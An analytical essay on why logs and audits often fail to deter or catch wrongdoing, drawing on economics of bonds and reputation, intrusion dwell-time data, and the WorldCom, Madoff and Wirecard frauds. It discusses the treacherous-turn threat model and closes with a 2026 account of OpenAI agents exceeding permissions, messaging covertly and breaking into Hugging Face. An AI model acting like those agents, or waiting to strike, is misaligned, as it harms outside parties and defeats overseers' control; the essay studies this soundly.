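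Shavell's other remedies include extending liability to a parent company, requiring minimum assets, regulating safety directly and threatening imprisonment. Each has a drawback. A minimum-assets rule, for example, would exclude a chemical firm that could easily pay its expected losses of $100,000 but not the few million dollars its worst accident would cost. Extending liability works only if the parent company has enough money and some control over what the injurer does. If no company or insurer could cover the loss, only safety regulation and criminal law remain, and criminal law works only if a court can still convict.

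### Bonds, uncertain endings and reputation

For the ordinary final period, the standard remedy is to keep back something that the actor gets only after leaving with a clean record. The idea goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, and Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out the calculation. An official earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. If he takes a bribe b, he loses both the job and the bribe with probability p, and otherwise keeps both. He is indifferent between honesty and corruption when

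w − v = b(1 − p)/p.

To deter a bribe of 100 when the chance of detection is 0.2, the job must pay 400 more than the alternative. Becker and Stigler suggest selling officials the job for that 400 to avoid overpaying them. In theory, the state could then cut audits almost to zero and charge a correspondingly huge entry fee. Olken notes that the state would be tempted to dismiss honest officials and resell their jobs.

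Employers more often use deferred pay. In Edward Lazear's theory, as the economist Kevin Lang summarises it, workers accept low wages when young in exchange for higher wages later, which they forfeit if the employer catches them shirking. This stake takes years to build up, and none of it remains on the last day unless part is a pension that the employer can still withhold. Lang infers that such bonds must be costly, because otherwise firms would rely on them instead of monitoring workers.

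Some evidence suggests that such stakes matter. Olken describes a study by Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky of a corruption crackdown in Buenos Aires hospitals in 1996. The prices that hospitals paid for identical supplies fell by 14.6 per cent in the first nine months, then rose by 5 points as auditing eased. Well-paid purchasing officers secured noticeably lower prices than badly paid ones only in this later phase, by roughly 2.5 per cent for each extra 10 per cent of pay. One reading is that intense auditing deterred everyone, and that a good salary made a difference once auditing was moderate. Without any auditing, officers would not have risked losing their salaries.

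A bond does little to deter a seizure of control, because whoever succeeds can take the bond too, or gains so much that losing it is trivial. An AI agent also has no money of its own to post as a bond, and a deposit from its developer would influence only the developer.

An uncertain end date usually deters better than a known one. The employee who could gain 100 stays honest if he thinks the job is more likely than not to continue, since his expected loss at even odds is 0.2 × 1,000 × 0.5 = 100. A developer might likewise avoid telling an agent which run will be its last. But an actor planning to seize control chooses the end date itself. If it fears that the developer may replace it any day, it has a reason to act sooner, perhaps before it is ready. Acting early may help the overseers if the attempt fails.

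Reputation can also sustain cooperation despite backward induction. David Kreps and colleagues showed in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) that players may rationally cooperate if they are unsure about each other's options or motives. If there is a small chance that your opponent always copies your last move, you do well to cooperate, and your opponent does well to act like such a player even if he isn't one. Both cooperate until the last few rounds, when they defect.

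This result explains why an agent might behave well in the middle of a relationship, and why that behaviour is weak evidence of how it will act at the end. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent would seize control if it could, and then reads 1,000 transcripts that show no misconduct. If an agent with that intention would also have behaved perfectly in all of them, the developer should still think the chance is 10 per cent.

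The remaining remedy is to limit what any one act can achieve, and it works best against a seizure of control. Harlow Joinery's payments agent could spend at most £20,000 under its grant, so after the agent's worst transfer the firm was still in business and could withdraw the agent's access. Such limits keep S above zero because they leave someone able to impose it. They have to cover the total as well as each act, because a thousand transfers of £18,400 would ruin Harlow, and because agents can combine, as those in the July incident did. They are also a form of control before the act, though the log helps people set them and check that they hold.

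### Would a misaligned AI wait?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning in 2014 to a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend. While it is weak, such an AI does best by cooperating, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter. In his story, researchers test it in a sandbox, a closed environment, until the results are as good as they could be, and then let it out. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it strikes without warning. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. The AI's earlier record would be accurate and complete, but anyone who relied on it to judge the AI's goals would get them wrong.

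*Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity has essentially lost once it faces a rogue superintelligence: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Any disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much less capable system, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it. For instance, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could claim that the answer was to build better AI for defence, and faster.

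A review of the book in Lawfare calls its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody has settled whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. If success is uncertain, punishment can matter again, because it can still reach an actor who fails. Let q be the chance of success, G the gain from it, L the loss from being punished after a failure, and p now the chance that overseers trace and punish a failed attempt. The attempt is not worthwhile if

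q × G < (1 − q) × p × L.

The table gives the chance of success above which an attempt pays.

| Gain from success compared with loss from punishment | Every failure punished | Half of failures punished | One failure in ten punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 10 times as large | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 times as large | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Good logs move the actor towards the left of the table, so they can deter attempts that are unlikely to succeed. But if control is worth 100 times what the AI stands to lose, they deter only attempts with less than a 1 per cent chance of success. A harsher punishment for failure also makes a patient AI wait until its chances are better, so there will be fewer attempts but a larger share of them will succeed. The overseers gain from this only if they can use the extra time to keep q low.

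The second reply to Bostrom is that failed attempts leave evidence. An AI would probably need many steps to seize control, such as acquiring credentials or copying itself to other machines, and only the last would put it beyond reach. If people read the log during the earlier steps, they can intervene whether or not the log deters the AI. An AI might also misjudge its chances and try too early. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from that last step, but their transcripts recorded their plans.

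Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would make few such mistakes, and that evidence from weaker systems may not persuade anyone. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, favours an immediate halt to advancing general AI, but examines how likely a warning shot is to convince the many people who are waiting for more evidence. The disagreement is partly about how gradually AI systems become able to win. Records have time to be useful if there is a long period in which systems can try and fail, but if a system passes quickly from harmless to unstoppable, people will have read only the logs from its harmless period.

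The third reply is that an AI may have something to lose even when a single run of it does not. A developer that catches one copy attempting a takeover can retrain or withdraw every copy of the same model, which makes L much larger for a copy that cares about the others. One of the July agents left advice for its successor, but that took little effort and doesn't show that the agent would have given up anything for the successor's sake. Copies that share a goal would also share the benefits of success, so caring about the other copies raises G as well as L. If the developer has already announced when it will retire the model, the copies will soon be gone however they behave, so the threat to withdraw them loses most of its deterrent effect.

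## How do intruders stay hidden in networks that log their activity?

People can still catch an actor that punishment doesn't deter, if they read the log in time. Companies record much of what happens on their computers, but intruders still stay in their networks for weeks or months. Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, tracks dwell time, the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them. Its annual report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), gives a median dwell time of 14 days for all its 2025 cases and 122 days for the espionage cases among them.

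### From event to containment

Suppose an intruder steals the password of an accounts clerk at Harlow Joinery and copies the customer database at two in the morning. Five things have to happen for the log to help.

| Step | What has to happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The server records the query and the account that made it | The device keeps no such record |
| Collection | The entry reaches a central store, which keeps it | Nobody forwards it, or the store deletes it too soon |
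| Detection | A rule matches the entry and raises an alert | The query looks like the nightly backup |
| Triage | An analyst reads the alert and judges it serious | The alert waits behind hundreds of false ones |
| Containment | Staff lock the account and end its open sessions | The intruder has a second way in |

If each step works four times in five, independently of the others, all five work only about one time in three.

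Recording often fails on equipment that people forget about. Many companies rely on endpoint detection and response, software that runs on laptops and servers and watches what programs do there. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns that this software can't run on devices at the edge of a network, such as routers and remote-access gateways. It often can't run on hypervisors either, the systems that let one physical computer act as many. An intruder who controls a hypervisor can copy a server's entire virtual disk, including passwords, without ever logging in to the server. The server's own log could be complete and unaltered and still contain no trace of the theft.

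Collection fails when companies delete logs too early. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives intruders hidden access, lasted 393 days on average, but companies commonly keep logs for only 90. By the time anyone notices, the entries from the first ten months have gone. Investigators then can't establish how the intruder got in, or rule out that they took everything, and Mandiant notes that the company may have to assume the worst and disclose it. (Some intruders also delete the logs themselves.)

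*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains that detection rules follow one of two strategies. Signature detection looks for behaviour already identified as an attack, so it tends to miss new methods. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular user or computer. It can catch new methods, but a patient intruder may gradually train the system to treat the intrusion as normal.

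Intruders can avoid both by behaving like staff. They sign in with stolen passwords and use the administration tools already on the network, which leaves little for a signature to match. North Korean IT workers hired under false identities have genuine accounts, so every log entry is accurate except for the employee's identity. The median dwell time in these cases was also 122 days, and several of the workers stayed for more than a year.

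### A thousand alerts, ten of them real

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company logs one million sessions, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 99 per cent of malicious sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It will flag about ten malicious sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so an analyst who opens one of these alerts has about a 1 per cent chance of finding an intruder.

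In Axelsson's notation, I is an intrusion, A is an alert and ¬I means no intrusion. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alert is real:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

= (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098.

People who overlook how rare intrusions are expect most of the alerts to be real, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Reducing false alarms helps much more than raising the detection rate to 100 per cent, which would add only a tenth of a real alert on average.

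| False alarms per harmless session | Total alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,010 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 110 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 11 | 91% |

For half the alerts to be real, the share of harmless sessions that trigger false alarms must be about as small as the share of all sessions that are malicious. Axelsson reached a similar result for a small office with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every malicious record and flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alerts would be false. He expected the problem to get worse as faster computers produced more records without attracting proportionately more intruders.

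An analyst who spent ten minutes on each of 1,010 alerts would need 168 hours, or 21 working days. Analysts who know that 99 in 100 alerts are false will probably start to skim. Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection, but he drew on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

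One remedy is to combine alerts. If two detectors have the error rates above and err independently, requiring both to fire would leave about ten real alerts and one false one. In practice, they often make the same mistakes, because a technician repairing a server at midnight can set off both. A long intrusion also gives defenders more chances to detect it, since the intruder may trip a rule on any day, but somebody has to connect alerts that may each look minor. The same arithmetic applies to a model that checks AI agents' transcripts for misconduct, if misconduct is rare.

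### Target, Starwood and the State Department

In 2013, thieves stole payment card data from the American retailer Target. Its security software raised alerts during the intrusion, but staff did not act on them, and the company confirmed the theft only after the US Justice Department contacted it. Recording, collection and detection had all worked, but triage failed. The base-rate problem helps explain that failure, since a real alert may look much like the false ones around it. For the same reason, a better detector might not have helped unless it produced fewer false alarms or somebody had the time and authority to respond.

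An intruder went unnoticed in the network of the hotel group Starwood from 2014 until 2018. Marriott bought Starwood, including the compromised network, in 2016. It discovered the intrusion after a security tool flagged a query to the guest database. If Marriott had relied on logs kept for 90 days, it would have had no entries from before it bought the company.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes an intrusion in which a log did lead to discovery. The Board, a panel of the US Department of Homeland Security, investigated how a group linked to China had read email hosted by Microsoft. The group used authentication tokens signed with a Microsoft key. Servers accept such tokens in place of a password. According to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*, the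 intrusion affected 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

The State Department found the intrusion before Microsoft did. According to CIO Dive, it had a premium Microsoft licence that included more detailed logs, and its staff had written their own detection rule, called "Big Yellow Taxi". ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* explains that the rule used MailItemsAccessed log entries, which record access to messages in a mailbox. The department noticed something odd on 15 June 2023 and told Microsoft the next day. A customer without the premium licence would not have had the MailItemsAccessed entries. After lawmakers criticised Microsoft for charging extra for such logs, the company agreed that July to provide more detailed logs free.

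Logging helped here, but only up to a point. IT Brew's *Microsoft email intrusion should never have happened, Cyber Safety Review Board says* (2024) reports that the intruders had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* reports that the department lost about 60,000 emails. The discovery let Microsoft and its customers stop further theft, but it could not undo what had already been taken. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

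### Why dwell time has fallen

Mandiant's figures show that detection has become much faster since 2011.

| Year | Median dwell time, all cases (days) | Found by the victim (days) | Reported by outsiders (days) | Share found by the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
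| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

Victims used to learn of nearly all intrusions from outsiders, such as the police or a security company. By 2017 victims were finding 62 per cent themselves, but the share has not exceeded that since. Dwell time later fell because both victims and outsiders discovered intrusions faster, and partly because intruders changed what they do.

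Ransomware intruders encrypt a victim's files and then announce themselves to demand payment, so the dwell time ends even if no one has read a log. CISO MAG reports that Mandiant attributed the fall in median dwell time to 24 days in 2020 both to better detection and to a surge in ransomware and other extortion. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024) gives a 2023 median of 5 days for ransomware, 13 days for everything else, and 10 days overall, so ransomware lowered the median by about three days that year. The effect may have been larger in 2020, but most of the improvement since 2011 must have had other causes.

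Mandiant attributes the recent rise to 14 days mainly to espionage and the North Korean workers. Ransomware's smaller share of cases, down from 23 per cent in 2023 to 13 per cent in 2025, probably contributed too. The jump from 11 to 25 days in cases reported by outsiders is more doubtful, because attackers' own ransom notes seem to be included in the 2024 figure but excluded from the 2025 one. Google Cloud gave separate 2024 medians of 26 days for cases reported by outside organisations and 5 days for those reported by attackers, so outside organisations were probably about as slow in both years.

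The 14-day median also leaves out intrusions that are never found. In 2025, 61.6 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated were found within 30 days. If one intrusion in five is never found, fewer than half of all intrusions are found within 30 days, and the true median is over a month. Nobody knows what proportion is never found. Mandiant's cases also come from organisations that called in investigators, and may differ from other intrusions.

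Dwell time can also understate how long an intruder was active. It leaves out response time, when the intruder may still be active, and it starts from the earliest evidence investigators can find. If a company has deleted its old logs, a three-year intrusion may look like a three-month one.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) reports that dwell times in 2017 ranged from less than a week to over 2,000 days. The share of cases lasting more than six months has since fallen, from 32 per cent in 2018 to about 12 per cent in 2025. But intruders who want to stay unnoticed still often manage it for months. Some of the shortest dwell times come from ransomware intruders, who do not try to stay hidden for long.

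### Detection time and the intruder's speed

Whether 14 days is fast enough depends on how quickly an intruder can do what they came for. Companies hire Mandiant's red teams to break in as real attackers would, and Mandiant says these teams typically reach their objectives in five to seven days. Only 41.5 per cent of the intrusions in its 2025 cases were discovered within a week, so an intruder as fast as a red team would have finished before discovery in more than half of them. Real intruders may be slower, and even late discovery can stop a spy from reading future email. But discovery in the second week makes little difference to an intruder who wants only one copy of a database.

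In 2025 ransomware cases, the median dwell time was 5 days when the attacker announced the intrusion and 12 days when the victim discovered it. Victims tend to discover the slower attacks because a fast attacker finishes before they have a chance to find anything, so the longer median doesn't mean that victims are slow to look. Some attackers also destroy the victim's means of recovery first. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes one case in which attackers wiped millions of backup objects from cloud storage.

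Early warnings have also become more urgent. In 9 per cent of the 2025 investigations, one group broke in and passed its access to another. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time to that hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell access, but now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. The second group may not use them immediately, so defenders sometimes have more than 22 seconds before serious harm begins.

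In one case from 2025, a fake browser update infected a computer, and about 70 minutes later a second group of intruders began working by hand. That group then destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert could have read seven in that time, and the alert for the fake update would probably have been marked as minor.

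## Why have large accounting frauds lasted for years despite full audit trails?

A fraud in a company's accounts usually runs for months while its entries are in the books. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, based on a survey of members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median for frauds that falsified financial statements was 24 months. The fraud at the telephone company WorldCom lasted about three years, and the financier Bernard Madoff's lasted at least sixteen.

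### How accountants test a record

In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk records every transaction as a debit in one account and an equal credit in another. If Harlow Joinery pays £500 for timber, its clerk debits "materials" and credits "cash". Total debits must equal total credits, so a mistyped figure or a missing debit or credit soon shows up. But the books still balance if the clerk puts the right amount in the wrong account or records timber that nobody delivered.

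The audit trail leads from a figure in the published accounts to the ledger, then to a journal entry with its date and author, and then to a source document such as an invoice or bank statement. Forensic accountants, who investigate suspected fraud, trace entries back to these documents to find invented transactions, and work forwards from documents to the books to find omitted ones. They also ask banks, customers and suppliers to confirm balances directly, and search for unusual entries, such as large round sums added after the quarter had ended.

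Checking entries against source documents can fail when the documents are good forgeries. Fraudsters created false paper documents in 39 per cent of ACFE's cases and false electronic ones in 28 per cent, but false journal entries in only 9 per cent. An investigator who only checks that every entry has an invoice will therefore miss many frauds.

### WorldCom: real costs in the wrong account

From 1999 to early 2002, WorldCom's staff made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries, which Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003) traced for the company's board in *Report of Investigation*. The entries mostly concerned line costs, the costs of carrying calls and data, often over other companies' networks. In 1999 and 2000, staff reduced the reported line costs by about $3.3 billion, mainly by drawing improperly on sums set aside for future bills, and they switched to another method when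 those sums ran low.

A line cost is an expense, so it reduces profit immediately. When a company buys equipment that will last ten years, by contrast, it records an asset and spreads the cost over those years, which accountants call capitalising it. Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, had staff capitalise $3.5 billion of ordinary line costs over five quarters. For the first quarter of 2002, the adjustment amounted to this:

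| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid capacity (asset) | $818 million | |
| Line costs (expense) | | $818 million |

WorldCom's entry falsely recorded real costs as the purchase of an asset. The debits and credits matched, so the books balanced, but the entry turned a pre-tax loss of $578 million into a profit of $240 million.

The ledger showed the amounts and dates of the entries, but no document justified them. Betty Vinson, an accountant, entered $718 million on 12 April and $100 million on 17 April, and gave a colleague in another department the total on a Post-it note. Buford Yates, the director of general accounting, wrote "Where do I sign my confession?" to David Myers, the controller, after seeing an internal report that left out the adjustment.

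Many people in the accounting departments knew or suspected the entries were wrong. Some refused to make them, but Beresford and colleagues found that nobody took effective action to expose the entries until the spring of 2002. Employees feared for their jobs. They might have complained to the internal auditors, but those auditors reported partly to Sullivan, and Myers had kept them out of the part of the accounting system that showed head-office adjustments.

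The internal auditors came close to finding the fraud in late 2001. A chart they received put capital spending by "Corporate" at $2.3 billion, about a third of the company's total, and one of them asked what projects it covered. Investigators never established what answer he got. In their final report, the auditors put the figure at $174 million and noted in a footnote that it excluded line costs, among other things. They were reviewing how the company managed its spending, and left the financial statements to the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen.

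The auditors returned to the subject in May 2002. On 29 May an employee explained part of a discrepancy as "prepaid capacity", a term they apparently hadn't heard before. One of them, Gene Morse, gained access to the journal entries and quickly found the ones in question because the amounts were so large and round. A manager in operations had found similar entries within minutes of getting full access. On 17 June Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, and her colleague Glyn Smith asked Vinson what supported the entries. She referred them to Yates, who referred them to Myers, who admitted that he had no support and would not create any. WorldCom announced the false accounting on 25 June.

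The auditors took less than a month to expose entries that went back more than a year. They used records that WorldCom already had, but they first had to get access to the entries and insist on an explanation. Sullivan had asked them to wait until the third quarter, because he planned to write off the inflated assets in a restructuring. Had they agreed, the old entries would have stayed in the ledger, but the write-off would have hidden the false assets in a much larger loss that had an ordinary explanation.

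### Madoff and Wirecard: false records that agreed with each other

Tracing entries to documents would have worked less well on Madoff, because he supplied the documents. He told customers he was trading shares and options for them, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. He made up both the customers' statements and his own trading records, so a match between them would not have shown that the trades took place.

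The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had many chances to check Bernard Madoff's trading with an independent third party. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, led the inquiry behind *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*, which he completed in August 2009. In his Senate testimony the next month, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, Kotz (2009) said that the SEC received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 and conducted three examinations and two investigations. It came close to verifying the trading independently several times but never did. The Depository Trust Company (DTC), which appears in the table, is a clearing agency whose records would have shown whether Madoff held the shares.

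| When | Outside source | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | DTC's records | Obtained them from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2004–05 | Trade data from the National Association of Securities Dealers | Drafted a request but never sent it |
| 2004–05 | A firm that Madoff said cleared his trades | Asked, learned that his account showed no activity, and did not follow it up |
| 2006 | Madoff's account at DTC | Took the account number from Madoff but did not check the trading |

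Madoff expected the last of these to end his scheme. He later told the inspector general's office, "I thought it was the end, game over", according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*. The scheme continued until he confessed in December 2008.

The examiners who drafted the unsent request said that reviewing the data would have taken too long. Kotz's experts thought the data would have revealed the fraud, though that was easier to conclude because they already knew there was one. Still, it is hard to excuse the assistant director who received the reply showing no activity and did not share it with the examiners on the case.

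Examiners caught Madoff in contradictions, but asked him to explain them and accepted even implausible answers. In emails that the SEC found in 2004, employees of another firm had worked out from public information alone that the options exchanges did not handle enough trades for Madoff's supposed strategy, and that he couldn't plausibly have found anyone to take the other side privately. The inspector general found no evidence that personal connections to the Madoff family had influenced the examinations. He blamed inexperienced staff, poor planning and a narrow focus on whether Madoff was trading ahead of his customers.

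At Wirecard, a German payments company, the outside confirmation was forged. Wirecard's accounts included €1.9 billion that a trustee supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines, with documents to match. In June 2020 both banks said the documents were false, and Wirecard collapsed within days. A confirmation is useful only if whoever checks it receives it from the outside party by a route the suspect doesn't control. Insurance Journal (2009) quotes an SEC examiner who made the same point about Ponzi schemes, whose operators are "not going to hesitate to lie to create records".

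The phone call that Harlow's payments agent should have waited for needs the same precaution. The caller should use the number Harlow already had for the supplier, not the one in the email. A digital signature on the log would not replace the call, because a signed entry can still be false.

Checking with outsiders could have helped at WorldCom too. Sales representatives from Nortel, a telephone equipment maker, complained that they were not getting their fair share of WorldCom's capital spending. Beresford and colleagues suggest that some suppliers may have noticed the gap between the spending WorldCom reported and the equipment it bought. The sums set aside for future bills would have been harder to check this way, because they were estimates and a supplier that has not yet sent a bill can't always confirm what it will charge.

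### Who finds frauds, and how many go unfound

People tend to learn of fraud from someone who has seen it. In ACFE's cases, tips led to 43 per cent of discoveries, compared with 15 per cent for internal audit and about 2 per cent for external audit. More than half of the tips came from employees. Frauds found by external auditors had lasted a median of 18 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips and 7 for those caught by automated transaction monitoring. Each method may find a different kind of fraud, so automated monitoring would not necessarily have caught the 18-month frauds sooner.

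Those figures mostly describe frauds against a company. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds by large companies in the United States between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who had started the exposure, which wasn't always the person the press had credited.

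| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators and others outside the financial markets | 13% |
| The media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Private litigation | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job is to read company accounts, together found only one case in six. Dyck and colleagues think access to information explains much of this. An employee may come across a fraud during ordinary work, while an outside investigator has to look for it among thousands of honest transactions. But auditors' share of discoveries rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

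Employees also need a reason to speak. Of those who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82 per cent alleged that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed because of it. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often claim 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. So a company may get more use from its logs by protecting and rewarding the people who notice something wrong than by recording more.

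All these studies cover only detected frauds. ACFE's respondents each described the largest case they had recently investigated, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many frauds go undetected by using the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited both Enron and WorldCom. After the collapse, Andersen's other clients came under much closer scrutiny, which made any existing fraud more likely to come out.

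Suppose the same share of companies, F, was committing fraud among Andersen's former clients and among everyone else. Let d be the chance of detection in normal times and s the chance under the extra scrutiny. The share of companies exposed is then d × F in the ordinary group and s × F among the former clients. Dividing one by the other gives

(d × F) / (s × F) = d / s.

Since s cannot exceed 1, d cannot exceed this ratio. For example, if 1 per cent of ordinary companies and 3 per cent of former Andersen clients were exposed for fraud, people would normally detect at most a third of frauds.

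Dyck and colleagues also concluded from the real data that about a third of frauds are detected, though their estimates ranged from 29 to 52 per cent depending on how they defined fraud. They estimate that an average of 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud each year. Their method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies to begin with, which may not be true given Andersen's record with Enron and WorldCom. If its clients were more fraudulent, the method would underestimate how often fraud is detected. The results held up when the researchers adjusted for differences such as industry, but no such check can rule out every difference.

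### What the trail achieves afterwards

After someone discovers a fraud, the records that failed to reveal it can become good evidence. Ebbers, WorldCom's chief executive, went to prison after Sullivan, who had pleaded guilty, testified against him at trial. Madoff pleaded guilty and died in prison. In ACFE's cases, victims referred 54 per cent to the police or prosecutors, and 72 per cent of those referrals ended in a conviction, which is roughly two in five of all the cases. Many employers thought dismissal was punishment enough, and about a third of those who didn't refer a case cited fear of bad publicity.

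Money lost to fraud is hard to recover. Of the organisations in ACFE's survey, 56 per cent recovered nothing, 29 per cent recovered part of their losses and 15 per cent recovered everything. Delay also increases the loss. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years.

WorldCom's accountants could reverse the false entries, but not the decisions people had made by trusting them. Investors had bought shares and lenders had lent money based on profits that didn't exist. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy less than a month after announcing the false entries, and later wrote off about $80 billion of the stated value of its assets.

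Madoff's customers recovered far more than most fraud victims. Irving Picard, the court-appointed trustee responsible for recovering their money, calculated their claims from records of deposits and withdrawals and ignored the invented profits on their statements. A customer who had deposited $1 million and withdrawn $400,000 had a claim for $600,000, even if her final statement showed $3 million. If she had withdrawn $1.5 million instead, she would have had no claim, and Picard could have sued her for at least some of the extra $500,000, since it was other customers' money.

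Picard sued people and funds that had taken out too much, and has so far recovered well over half of the money that customers with valid claims had lost. The false trading records were little help in this, but the deposits and withdrawals were useful because money had actually moved and banks had their own records of it.

Even customers who recovered every dollar they had deposited lost what they could have earned elsewhere, sometimes over decades. Others had spent their withdrawals in good faith before learning they might have to repay them. People who invested through another fund could not claim from Picard directly, though a separate Justice Department fund later compensated many of them.

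Repaying one group of investors in full can also hide a loss to others. In 1992 the SEC suspected that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme, and it made sure that all the associate's customers got their money back. Madoff had been investing that money, and Kotz criticises the SEC for apparently not considering that Madoff might have taken the repayments from his other clients.

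## What happened when AI companies searched their agents' logs in 2026?

For weeks or months in 2026, the logs of two AI companies held evidence of break-ins by the companies' own agents. Staff understood the evidence only after another company had gone public about an incident. WorldCom's ledger had likewise recorded wrongdoing that nobody pieced together at the time.

### OpenAI's 55 days

The July break-in at Hugging Face followed a long series of events inside OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives dates for both what the agents did and what staff noticed. The agents left messages for one another in an internal service meant only to supply them with software.

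| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | One leaves a note asking for a missing file; others find such notes and add their own | – |
| About 26 May | Some reach the internet without permission | A team sees the notes and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Some gain administrator rights over the software service | An alert on 27 June; responders trace it to the ExploitGym hacking test, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
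| 4–7 July | Heavy activity makes the service crash | An alert on 5 July; staff take the service offline, rebuild it, and restart hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 16–17 July | – | Hugging Face discloses the break-in; OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
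| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert at 12:03 UTC; responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | – | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI made the link 55 days after a team first saw the notes, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The agents took under 13 hours, about a hundredth of those 55 days, to get from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrative access across several groups of them.

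That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the 13 hours cover the fastest stage of the attack, while the 55 days start from much milder misconduct. A better guide to how fast OpenAI needed to respond is the time from the agents' return to the internet, just after midnight on 8 July, to the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's secrets, early on 11 July. A response within three days would have prevented the break-in.

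This response never came, even though the monitoring worked on 27 June and the responders identified both the right test and the message board. On 5 July they found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the service. They repaired the software, withdrew a shared password and reported the flaw to the software's maker, but let the tests resume two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not at that point know about the message board or see why messages between agents mattered. The company seems to have treated the episode as a software fault, when it also needed to ask what the agents were trying to do. It now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

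A comparison of two companies' records finally settled the matter. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after a break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access a week earlier.

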